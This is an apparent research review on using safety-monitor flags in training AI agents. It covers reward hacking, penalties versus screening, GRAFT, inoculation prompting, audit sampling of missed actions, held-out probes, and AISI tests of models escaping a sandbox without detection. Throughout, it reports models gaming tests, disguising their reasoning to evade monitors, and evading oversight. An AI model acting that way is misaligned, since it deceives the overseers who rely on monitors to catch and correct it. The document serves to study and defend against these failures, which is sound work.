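| Medical questions | Redesigned probe | −22.4% |
| Medical questions | Redesigned judge | −23.2% |
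| Biographies | Redesigned probe | −9% |
| Biographies | Redesigned judge | −86.2% |

On the medical task, both monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of correct answers. The original probe had not helped on this task. The new threshold raised its recall from 18% to 75%, but also its false-positive rate from 10% to 48%. Penalising that many honest answers could have ruined the training, whereas screening them out only left the model with fewer to learn from.

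The biography probe failed almost completely. In the table below, accuracy is the share of the model's factual claims that Wikipedia supported, and detail is the number of claims divided by 15, capped at 1.

| Biography training | Accuracy | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Loophole removed | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Loophole, redesigned probe | 0.11 | 0.88 |
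| Loophole, redesigned judge | 0.32 | 0.40 |

With the redesigned probe, the model still packed its biographies with claims, only about one in nine of which had support. The probe caught 68% of hacks in a test before training, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Screening and easier problems made the result slightly worse. The judge stopped the hacking, although the biographies remained less accurate than those of a model that had never had the loophole.

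### Why some runs stayed honest

The studies seem to disagree about strong penalties. Taufeeque and colleagues produced honest models by combining a high penalty with high KL regularisation, while strong penalties in Wong and colleagues' experiments increased the risk of evasion. The strength of the KL term may explain much of the difference. A larger penalty increases the incentive to evade, but a strong KL term prevents the model from learning hacks that the starting model almost never produces. Wong and colleagues set *β* to 0.001, a hundredth of Cundy and Gleave's usual value, so their models could move much further from the starting model. The two values aren't strictly comparable because the rewards differed, and Wong and colleagues did not test a higher *β*.

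It is unclear how dependable the combination is. Taufeeque and colleagues write in the conference version of their abstract that it reliably gives honest policies, but in the version on FAR.AI's website they write only that it can. The combination may also be hard to use in practice. A strong KL term slows all learning, and Cundy and Gleave point out that developers now use very low values when they train reasoning models.

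None of this would matter much if a monitor's errors were random, since training could not find a version that reliably escaped detection. But real monitors have blind spots, which can grow during training. Gupta and Joshi cite one checker that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

Cundy and Gleave, Egashira and colleagues, and Wong and colleagues all trained small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. The problem could be easier or harder with larger models. Cundy and Gleave found that lie detectors become slightly more accurate as models grow, but larger models may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend among the sizes they trained, from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

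The researchers also knew in advance which unsafe behaviour to look for. Wong and colleagues could count hacks because they had built the loopholes themselves, and they used labelled examples of those hacks to set several of their monitors' thresholds. A log of blocked commands omits the unsafe commands that the monitor missed, and a developer would need those to tell whether the monitor's errors follow a pattern that the policy could learn.

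## Using flags without rewarding their absence

A developer who does not know where a monitor's blind spots are can still use its flags without rewarding the policy for avoiding flags. The developer can use them to choose which samples the policy learns from, or which part of the network stores what it learns, without changing the reward. The developer can also use flags to identify which task, instruction or training example to change.

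*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) includes a toy task that shows how these uses differ. A small model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns 1 point for the right answer. A flaw in the reward adds 0.1 points for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flags the last three words but never "indeed".

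| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Reward with a penalty of 2 | Reinforcement with screening | Reinforcement with GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | −0.9 | None | +0.05 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| A banana is actually green. | 0.1 | Yes | −1.9 | None | −0.95 |

GRAFT is the method that Ward and colleagues propose. The last two columns assume that the policy has just written these four answers. Each figure is the answer's reward minus 1.05, the average reward of the two unflagged answers. (Training also divides by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't change the signs or the order.)

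### What screening still selects for

The penalty makes "indeed" worth 2 points more than "actually". Screening removes that gap, but leaving a sample out has the same effect as giving it zero reinforcement. The flagged hack gets zero and the unflagged hack gets +0.05, so the policy still drifts towards "indeed". The pressure is much weaker than with a penalty, which may be why screening with a probe kept Wong and colleagues' models from shifting their activations but did not stop all hacking.

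Ward and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model on six toy tasks like this one. Penalties and screening both nearly eliminated the hacks that the monitor could detect but left high rates of the hacks that it could not.

A few missed samples can also do harm that ordinary tests do not reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary chat mixed with code that contained undisclosed security holes. Training on such code alone can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. With 20% insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard test questions. But when a system prompt told it to write its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure examples, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. Some misalignment remained even in models trained on 5% insecure code.

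Screening can easily leave that much behind. If a quarter of the samples are unsafe and the monitor catches 80% of them, about 6% of the remaining samples are unsafe.

### Storing the behaviour where it can be deleted

GRAFT keeps the flagged samples and controls which parameters they change. It freezes the original model and adds two adapters, which are small sets of new parameters in every layer. The retain adapter is for behaviour the developer wants, and the forget adapter is for behaviour the developer will delete. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the two together add about 0.7% to the number of parameters. Each training step works as follows:

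1. The model answers a batch of prompts with both adapters switched on, and the ordinary task reward scores the answers. Flags do not change the scores.
2. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the unflagged answers to the same prompt.
3. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. The model also works on separate anchor tasks with only the retain adapter switched on, and these update only the retain adapter.

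After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. If *G*ᵤ, *G*𝒻 and *G*ₐ are the updates that the unflagged, flagged and anchor samples call for, then

retain adapter: *G*ᵤ + 0 × *G*𝒻 + *G*ₐ

forget adapter: *G*ᵤ + 2 × *G*𝒻.

The doubling makes up for the update that the retain adapter doesn't receive. "Actually yellow" and "indeed yellow" then get the same total reinforcement, so training doesn't favor the word that the monitor misses. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would again act as a reward.

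The anchor tasks are included because the main training never runs the model in the form the developer will deploy. Ideally, they resemble the main task but have no loophole.

### A hack that the monitor could not see

The main test used Qwen3-8B and an arithmetic game from *Countdown-Code* (2026). The model receives some numbers and a target, such as 44, 19, 35 and 98, and must combine the numbers into an expression that equals the target. It returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it, and earns the reward if the solution passes the returned test. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that it must use each number exactly once, or by swapping in an easier problem. Ward and colleagues set their monitor to catch every instance of the first cheat and none of the others.

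The model started at a hack rate of 4.7% after fine-tuning on examples that included some cheating, which were meant to make it explore the hacks. When penalized for flags, it stopped replacing the test and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts, but a developer relying on the monitor would have seen no hacking.

With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of every kind to 1.6%. On a version of the game with no loophole, the solve rate rose by about 16 percentage points according to the paper's main text, but by 19 points according to an appendix, from 60.2% before training to 79.2% after. When the researchers let every sample update both adapters and then deleted one of them, the model still hacked in about 22% of attempts, so most of the benefit came from the routing.

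The retain adapter still learns from unflagged hacks, so it isn't obvious why they fade. In the arithmetic game, this is probably because they hardly ever appeared. Replacing the test already earned the full reward without penalty, so the model had little to gain from finding another hack. In some of the toy tasks, however, the model used unflagged hacks throughout training. Ward and colleagues suggest that once the forget adapter makes hacking likely, another hack requires only a small update, or that the forget adapter absorbs most of that update. They describe their evidence for both explanations as limited.

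### What GRAFT costs

In the toy tasks, Ward and colleagues also lowered the monitor's recall on the hacks it could detect. GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty at every recall level, and often reduced hacking substantially even at 10% recall. But the model often did worse at the task. Unflagged answers update both adapters, so some of what the model learns about the task can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed.

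GRAFT also needs some honest attempts to learn from. In one version of a number-sorting task, the model ended up hacking on every prompt, including those where hacking earned nothing, and never learned to sort. A penalty did slightly better there because it made some honest attempts worthwhile. Removing the anchor tasks made no significant difference in the arithmetic game, but reduced performance to almost zero in two of the six toy tasks.

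The method fails if what the forget adapter learns from flagged hacks does not carry over to unflagged ones. When Ward and colleagues swapped which words the monitor could detect in an addition task, the model still hacked about 60% of the time after they deleted the adapter. The toy results also don't come from routing alone, because the anchor samples, a fifth of the total, carried a penalty for flags. The researchers deliberately chose tasks where penalties led to evasion, and their monitors were simple rules. An LLM judge's blind spots may be harder to predict.

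In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) independently compared GRAFT with a method based on prompts. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught a wanted and an unwanted habit together, such as writing Python and hard-coding the expected test results. Gemma-4-31B hard-coded its answers on 2.3% of new problems with GRAFT and 5.3% with prompts, but it solved only 32.3% correctly with GRAFT, compared with 67.0% with prompts. The gap in correct solutions was smaller for OLMo, which solved 49.9% with GRAFT and 60.3% with prompts.

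Another experiment by Ward and colleagues suggests that GRAFT can make a model resist instructions to hack, which even perfect screening does not do. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recordings of coding agents, half of which contained reward hacks, and labelled only a fifth of those hacks. They then told the trained models to hack. The GRAFT model hacked on none of 99 tasks, while the original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked on about 30%. They did only one training run per method, and a model that ignores an instruction to hack may also be ignoring its user. Without the instruction, models trained with nearly all the methods hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks.

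### Filtering before distillation

A developer can also let the policy finish training, even if it learns to hack, and apply the monitor afterwards. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes collecting transcripts from the finished model, removing those that contain hacks, and training the original base model to imitate the rest. This imitation step, called distillation, takes far less compute than reinforcement learning, so the developer can repeat the process with a better filter.

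The filter can be less reliable here than during reinforcement learning, because the model that writes the transcripts stays fixed, so hacks that the filter misses do not become more common. The developer can also choose tasks on which the model seldom hacks, or fine-tune it to behave well on them first. This may be impossible during the original training, because attempts that hack part of a task can still teach the model something useful.

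The proposal depends on a filter recognising every transcript that could pass on a bad habit, and it may not be able to. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the standard demonstration, in which a model instructed to love cats continues sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also comes to love cats. The transfer is most consistent when both models derive from the same model, as they would if a developer distilled a policy back into its own base model. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering by content may therefore not control which traits the second model inherits.

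There is some evidence of this with reward hacking itself. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* used a prompt to steer a model towards hacking, then removed every answer in which it had hacked. Fine-tuning the model on the remaining answers, without the prompt, still made it more likely to hack. One commenter suggests that the prompt had influenced all the answers, including the honest ones.

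How much this matters depends on whether models that learn to hack also misbehave in other ways. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack Anthropic's own coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, set out to reproduce the result with open models. Dubiński and colleagues note that one of MacDiarmid's models remained misaligned in certain contexts even after later training on human feedback. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports models that learned a wide range of hacks and showed very little misbehaviour beyond seeking reward. These conflicting results are a reason to test a distilled model on more than the hacks the filter targeted.

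### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions instead of the samples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on programming solutions that worked only for the visible test case. They added an instruction to each training prompt asking for code that passes that test and fails on most other inputs. They left the instruction out at test time, and these models wrote more general solutions than models trained on the same data without it.

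The likely reason is that a model changes little when it is trained to do something it would have done anyway. In a single choice between hacking and not hacking, fine-tuning on a hack that the model would choose with probability *p* raises its preference for hacking in proportion to 1 − *p*. That factor is 0.95 if *p* is 5%, but only 0.10 if the instruction raises *p* to 90%. The model also ties what it does learn to an instruction that it will not normally see again.

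Wichers and colleagues found the pattern this explanation predicts. Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training were usually better at preventing it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where the original model followed such instructions at all. Unrelated instructions, such as one to answer in English, did not work. The method reduced unwanted behaviour in four settings, including false agreement with a user's arithmetic and abusive replies on Reddit.

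Small changes in wording can matter a lot. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

The monitor can miss some cases and still be useful, as long as its override log reveals what kind of behaviour the instruction should name. The developer can then add the instruction to every sample, including those the monitor missed. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of task performance when they added such instructions to clean data, although on one dataset the model became worse at following instructions in general.

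Results in reinforcement learning are mixed. In *Countdown-Code*, two models hacked in nearly every training attempt when given an inoculating instruction, and almost never after the researchers removed it. In Ward and colleagues' test on the same game, the method reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that simple prompts that work in toy experiments do not scale. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic nevertheless used the method in high-risk parts of training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

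The instruction has to be present during the training itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same protection in advance by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. This earlier training did not prevent broader misalignment when the model later learned to hack.

#### Bringing the behaviour back

Inoculation leaves the behaviour in the model, where the right prompt can bring it out. Dubiński and colleagues used training data that leads GPT-4.1 to say it is Hitler in 31% of answers to questions in a certain format. When the training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the models almost never did so without the instruction but did so nearly every time with it. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Hidden-State Similarity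 Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) explains part of this. The prompts that revive the behaviour most strongly put the model in an internal state close to its state during training.

Training a model on its own answers reduced the problem for GPT-4.1 but not for Qwen3-32B. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers and then asked unrelated questions under the exact training instruction. It gave misaligned replies to 11.6% of these questions if the training answers were its own, and to 21.6% if they came from another model. Only the version trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under prompts that resembled or reversed the instruction.

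Africa and Holmes replace the English instruction with a new token (a unit of text) that users cannot type and the developer removes before release. In one test, typing the English instruction made an ordinary inoculated model give misaligned answers 32% of the time, compared with 0.1% for their version. The method did not work for false agreement or harassment. An attacker with access to the weights could also bring back much of the behaviour in two of the three models, because the method hides the behaviour, whereas GRAFT deletes it.

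#### Changing the prompt after the answer

An inoculating instruction can make a model hack so often during reinforcement learning that it produces few honest attempts to learn from. Recontextualisation avoids this by having the model answer under a prompt that discourages hacking, then training on the answer as if it were a reply to a prompt that permits hacking. A coding agent's prompt might be "do not edit the tests" while it works and "you may edit the tests" when the algorithm calculates the update. If the model still hacks and earns a reward, it learns to hack when it has permission.

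Azarbal and colleagues proposed the method in 2025 and reported that it reduces this kind of gaming without changing the reward. Neither Ward and colleagues nor Africa and Holmes included it in their comparisons. The method also moves training away from what the model would write under the training prompt, and in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments a similar mismatch made hidden triggers stronger.

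### Repairing the task

Under all these methods, the task still rewards the unsafe act. If the developer can remove that reward, it matters less that the monitor misses some cheats. In the arithmetic game, all three cheats work by editing something the model is not supposed to change. A grader that takes only the model's expression and checks it against the original numbers with its own copy of the test would stop all three. The monitor detected only one of them, but its flags would have been enough for a developer to find the shared cause.

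In the break-even condition, the repair lowers the reward for an undetected unsafe act (*U*) below the average reward for an honest attempt (*S*), so honest attempts earn more reward on average even without a penalty.

A partial repair can help too. In one version of the game, Ward and colleagues told the model in half the prompts that only its expression would count, and graded those responses accordingly. Every method they tested then reached roughly the same solve rate, and inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on hacking. The model could keep learning arithmetic on the repaired half, even if it always cheated on the rest.

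For the coding agent that deletes a shared folder to free disk space, the developer could change the reward to count only space freed among the agent's own files, or remove the agent's permission to delete anything else. Either change also deals with the script that the monitor never catches. Changing the reward lets the agent learn that the deletion earns nothing, but an agent that has only lost permission may try the deletion again in the next environment that allows it.

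Not every task has this kind of fix. The biography task from Wong and colleagues encouraged invented facts because it rewarded detail, and it may be hard to design a reward without that flaw when users want detailed biographies.

### Turning a flag into a principle

A written principle can cover many situations, not just the one addressed by a single correction. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes the original version of Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. A model answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. The model repeats the criticism and rewriting several times with randomly chosen principles, and the developer then fine-tunes the model on the final version.

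With an override log, the developer could choose a principle that fits each flag. For example, Claude Code's "Irreversible Local Destruction" flag might become a rule that an agent should find out who uses a file, or ask, before deleting it. The model would rewrite the blocked step under that rule, and a reviewer would check the result. The developer could also apply the rule to sessions the monitor didn't flag, which might correct some of the monitor's misses.

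The monitor's approval can't replace that reviewer, for the same reason it can't validate a blocked agent's second attempt. Constitutional AI also has a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which another model scores the answers, and a policy can exploit that model's blind spots as it can any judge's.

Another method, Open Character Training, avoids live scoring. A more capable model is shown the principles and answers, the model in training answers without seeing them, and DPO trains it to prefer the more capable model's answer to its own. This assumes that the more capable model follows the principles well, which someone would still have to check for the commands in question.

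The essay argues that targeted fixes after a detection encourage good behaviour more than a standing penalty does, and produce less hidden misbehaviour. That is plausible, but the essay cites no experiment on overrides. The corrected examples would also need to resemble the agent's real work. Dubiński and colleagues took a model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour. The model then almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them about ten times as often (0.41% of the time) when the prompt asked for a Python string.

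### Repairing the reasoning

A developer who has already penalised a model's reasoning may be able to repair it with Bakker and Anwar's method, which rewards reasoning for being informative about the output. The method builds on *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), which added the same kind of reward while a monitor's penalty was still being applied.

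The penalty alone reduced hacking for about 400 steps on Python problems where the model saw two tests and a third was hidden. The model then learned to disguise its reasoning and went back to hacking. With the added reward, it stopped hacking over the course of training. Hacking never became established on a set of maths problems, and it fell but did not disappear on a third task, translating mathematics into a formal language.

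The added reward is low if reasoning from the model's other attempts makes the output just as likely, so copying the answer into the reasoning gains little when every attempt reaches the same answer. To test this, the researchers told a larger model that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of its reasoning that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, but its average informativeness score rose only slightly.

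Bakker and Anwar later removed the monitor and the task reward, and used only this signal to repair a model that had learned to hide its hacks.

| Model | Outputs that hack | Correct solutions | Monitor's recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informative reasoning only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Informative reasoning, with a limit on other changes | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

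The limit in the last row restricts how far the model can change the output that follows a given piece of reasoning, which makes it harder for the model to give old words a private meaning. It also gave the best balance of correct solutions and false alarms. By these figures, hacks the monitor missed fell from about 85% of outputs to about 17%.

The model was not explicitly trained to stop hacking. Bakker and Anwar traced the improvement mainly to the model writing out lines of reasoning that had led it to correct code all along. A model with no honest solution to fall back on might instead describe its hacks more openly and keep using them. Bakker and Anwar have tested the repair only on deliberately damaged models, and do not yet know whether it would last through another round of training against a monitor.

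## Testing whether fewer overrides mean a safer policy

Suppose a developer retrains a coding agent on its override log, and overrides fall from 100 to 10 per 10,000 actions. Before retraining, the monitor caught 80% of unsafe actions and raised no false alarms, so the agent attempted 125 unsafe actions per 10,000 and 25 got through. Whether the retrained agent is safer depends on what share of its unsafe actions the monitor now catches.

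| | Before retraining | After, recall still 80% | After, recall down to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Unsafe actions attempted | 125 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Unsafe actions that got through | 25 | 2.5 | 90 |
| Missed actions expected in a review of 2,000 unflagged ones | 5 | 0.5 | 18 |

In the last column, the agent attempts nearly as many unsafe actions as before, and more than three times as many get through. If the monitor's recall had fallen to 29%, 10 overrides would mean the agent had attempted 35 unsafe actions and 25 had got through, the same number as before. Retraining has reduced the harm that gets past the monitor only if recall is still above 29%.

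The number of overrides is the same in both cases, so the developer has to look at the actions that the monitor let through.

### How many actions to review

If the monitor overrides *k* actions and passes *N*, and a reviewer finds *m* unsafe actions in a random sample of *n* passed ones, then

missed actions ≈ *N* × *m*/*n*

recall ≈ *k*/(*k* + missed actions).

Finding 18 missed actions in a sample of 2,000 implies about 90 in total and a recall of 10%. Allowing for sampling error, recall is probably between 7% and 16%, which is poor even at the upper end. Even a sample of 500 would probably expose a collapse like this, since it would contain 4.5 missed actions on average and would contain none only about 1% of the time.

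Showing that recall is still high takes far more work. If a review of *n* passed actions finds no missed ones, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of missed actions is below about 3/*n*. For 2,000 actions that is 0.15%, or 15 missed actions among the 9,990 that the monitor passed, so recall could still be as low as 40%. To rule out a recall below 80%, the developer would have to review about 12,000 passed actions and find no missed ones, which would require sampling from a longer period. A monitor with a recall of exactly 80% would usually fail that test, because 12,000 passed actions would contain three missed ones on average.

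Reviewers may find more unsafe actions per hour if they start with the unflagged actions that the monitor scored highest. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, many lies that the detector missed scored higher than truthful answers. The developer still needs a purely random sample, analysed separately, because a policy that has learned to evade the monitor may get low scores for its worst actions.

### Errors by the reviewer

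If the reviewer wrongly calls 1% of safe actions unsafe, a review of 2,000 actions produces about 20 false finds whatever the monitor's recall is. The total number of finds is then about 20 if recall has not dropped and about 38 if it has dropped sharply. In the first case, a developer who counted all 20 as real would estimate recall at 9% and reject a good policy. Having a second person check only the reported finds takes little work and removes most of these errors.

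Missed actions are harder to correct because nobody looks at them again. A reviewer as inattentive as the paid testers in Anthropic's study would find only two or three of the 18. Auditors should do better than those testers, and the developer can measure how many unsafe actions they catch by planting known ones in the sample. If the reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted actions, the developer divides the number of real unsafe actions found by 0.8 to estimate the total.

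The planted actions have to resemble the ones the policy would take. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), a case study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them.

The audit fails if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the monitor. A hurried human reviewer might accept the same excuses for a hack that an LLM judge accepted from Wong and colleagues' model. The reviewer should therefore see evidence that the policy did not write, such as the state of the files afterwards. With a robot, the developer can also switch the filter off in simulation and count the violations, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did with their drone.

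### Selecting with a detector instead of training on it

If the audit finds a kind of unsafe action that the monitor misses, the developer can build a detector for it. In a 2025 essay that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises, Matt MacDermott argued that adding such a detector to the training penalty wastes it.

MacDermott imagines a developer with a long list of training methods, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended. In this example, 90% of aligned models pass a test that 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to get around because every misaligned model that fails is nearly identical to one that passes.

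If the developer penalises failure during training, MacDermott expects training to make that small change. The finished models would then pass the test, but only 10% of them would be aligned, as before. Suppose the developer instead saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails and tries another method from the list. Of 1,000 candidates, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, whereas the 10% is a prediction about what training would do. Only 18% of candidates pass, so the developer has to train five or six on average to get one that does, which is expensive.

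MacDermott concedes that selection cannot make up for having too few aligned candidates. If 1% of candidates are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. More tests would help if their errors were independent. In the original example, a second test as good as the first would raise the chance from 50% to 90%. If the same models passed both tests, the chance would stay at 50%.

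The candidates may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every method on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure is evidence that none of the methods works, so the chance falls to 10% for a model that passes after one discarded candidate and to about 1% after two. A developer who keeps retraining the same agent on the same log with a new random seed is probably closer to this situation than to MacDermott's.

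#### When training on the test may be better

A reply to MacDermott's essay objects that training on a test can also change how many models are aligned in the first place. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

odds after passing = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass).

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and an aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Training on the test may push that ratio down to 1, in which case the developer learns nothing from a pass. But if training also raised the share of aligned models to 60%, the developer would do better than with selection, and with only one training run.

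According to the reply, this is most plausible early in training, when a model cannot yet fake the test and its values are still forming. The reply also describes a worse case than MacDermott's, in which training rewards a model for admitting few mistakes. A mostly honest model may find this harder than a dishonest one would, so passing the test would be a bad sign.

In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, training with lie detectors made models either more honest or better at evading the detector, depending on the detector's recall. MacDermott's assumption that the test is easy to evade is reasonable for a monitor with blind spots that the policy can find, but not for a drone's collision sensor.

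Selecting methods by their test scores can also cause some overfitting to the test. MacDermott acknowledges that developers use the scores of earlier attempts to choose the next method, rather than picking at random. In ordinary machine learning, this causes much less overfitting than training on the test data does. The risk grows if the developer keeps adjusting one failed model until it passes, because the developer is then in effect searching by hand for a nearby model that gets round the test.

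### What counts as held out

A held-out monitor is one whose verdicts never influence training. In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether a probe of the model's activations should be held out in this way. The dispute began with *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Some safety researchers had criticised Goodfire, a start-up that studies how models work internally, for working on what they called "the most forbidden technique".

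Nanda replies that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. Developers accept this for a model's outputs but not for its chain of thought, and Nanda sees no principled reason to rule out training on internal states. Activations might also reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda thinks experiments should determine whether the benefits outweigh the damage.

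Bronson Schoen replied in a comment that the important thing is to keep some detector out of training. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the chain of thought, and one who has trained on the chain of thought can still check the activations. If the developer then trains on the activations and no longer detects the bad behaviour, the model may have learned to hide it there as well, and the developer has nothing left to check. Schoen also expects companies to use any method that works unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who doubt the method.

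Nanda thinks "held out detector" is too broad a category. If training breaks linear probes, more complex probes may still work, and if it breaks the probe for one concept, probes for others may still work too. Nanda also doubts that there is much to lose yet, because no existing lie detector is reliable enough, whereas the chain of thought has already proved useful.

Nanda and Schoen disagree more about how much a developer should know before taking the risk than about the risk itself. Nanda defends research on small models, which doesn't endanger anyone's safety checks. Schoen's rule is safer for a company about to release an agent, because the company needs a working detector now and Nanda argues only that one might survive.

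#### Retraining the monitor with the policy

Nanda does worry about one technique, refitting the probe regularly during training, for example every 100 steps. A policy can evade a fixed probe just by moving its activations away from one pattern, and the developer can probably fit a new probe afterwards. If the developer keeps refitting the probe during training, the policy can evade it only by representing the behaviour in a form that no such probe can detect. Nanda expects regular refitting to make the training more effective, which would tempt developers to use it.

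A commenter questioned whether refitting adds any new danger. If the policy has shifted its activations once and a refitted probe can still read them, the next shift will probably be readable too, so the developer takes the same risk as before. Nanda answered that refitting repeatedly applies much more pressure. Even a constant risk adds up over many refits. If each refit had a 2% chance of ending in a model that no probe can read, 50 refits would have a 64% chance.

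### Whether a second detector still works

In experiments so far, refitting has worked better than Nanda expected. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also tested a stricter version of its constantly updated probe, discarding the probe after each update and fitting a new one from scratch. The results were similar, and a simple linear probe could still detect harmful content at the end of training. During training, the direction the probes read turned by up to about 90 degrees, so the final probe had almost nothing in common with the first. A developer who kept using the original probe as a check would have learned very little from it, even though the model still contained the information.

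*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared training against a single probe, ten probes together, and a classifier that reads the text. It then measured how well other probes could still recognise toxic text. The table gives the chance that a probe scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Trained against | Probes held out of training | Probes fitted afterwards |
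|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training against the text damaged the probes more than training against probes did. This is some evidence against Schoen's view that a developer who trains only on outputs leaves the activations unaffected and available for monitoring. It also suggests that a developer who does train on probes should use several, although all these runs used DPO, which produced less evasion than GRPO in Cundy and Gleave's experiments.

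*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* also supports Schoen. It trained open models with both a task reward and a reward for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. It used two tasks, a set of basic Python problems that the models could solve honestly and a task where only hacking earned the reward. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while they continued to hack, but linear probes on the activations during the reasoning still had high recall. Training also made these activations less like those during the answer, so a probe fitted on one set may not work on the other. Zhou and Tao mistakenly used a probe this way and got a reading near zero from a model that cheated almost all the time.

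Whether a second detector stays accurate after training seems to depend partly on how similar it is to the first. Judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training lost about as much accuracy as the judge used in training, presumably because the same text could cause errors in all of them. A probe, which does not read the text as a judge does, stayed accurate in the experiments on innocent-looking reasoning. But the toxicity results show that a different kind of detector can also lose accuracy, so the developer has to test the second detector again after training.

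### Policies that are becoming harder to monitor

Recall can fall even when nobody has trained against the monitor. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) calls a system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it. The institute tracked monitorability in pre-release tests of leading models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

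*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take up to about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could plan more of an unsafe action without leaving anything for a monitor to read. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

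A second experiment is closer to the problem of overrides. AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unreleased model code-named DERWENT.

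These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of all runs for Mythos 5.2. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the experiment does not show how often the released model would try to escape. It does show that a recall figure measured on one generation of models can be far too high for the next. If overrides fall after a developer moves to a newer model, the monitor may have become weaker relative to the policy even if the monitor itself has not changed.

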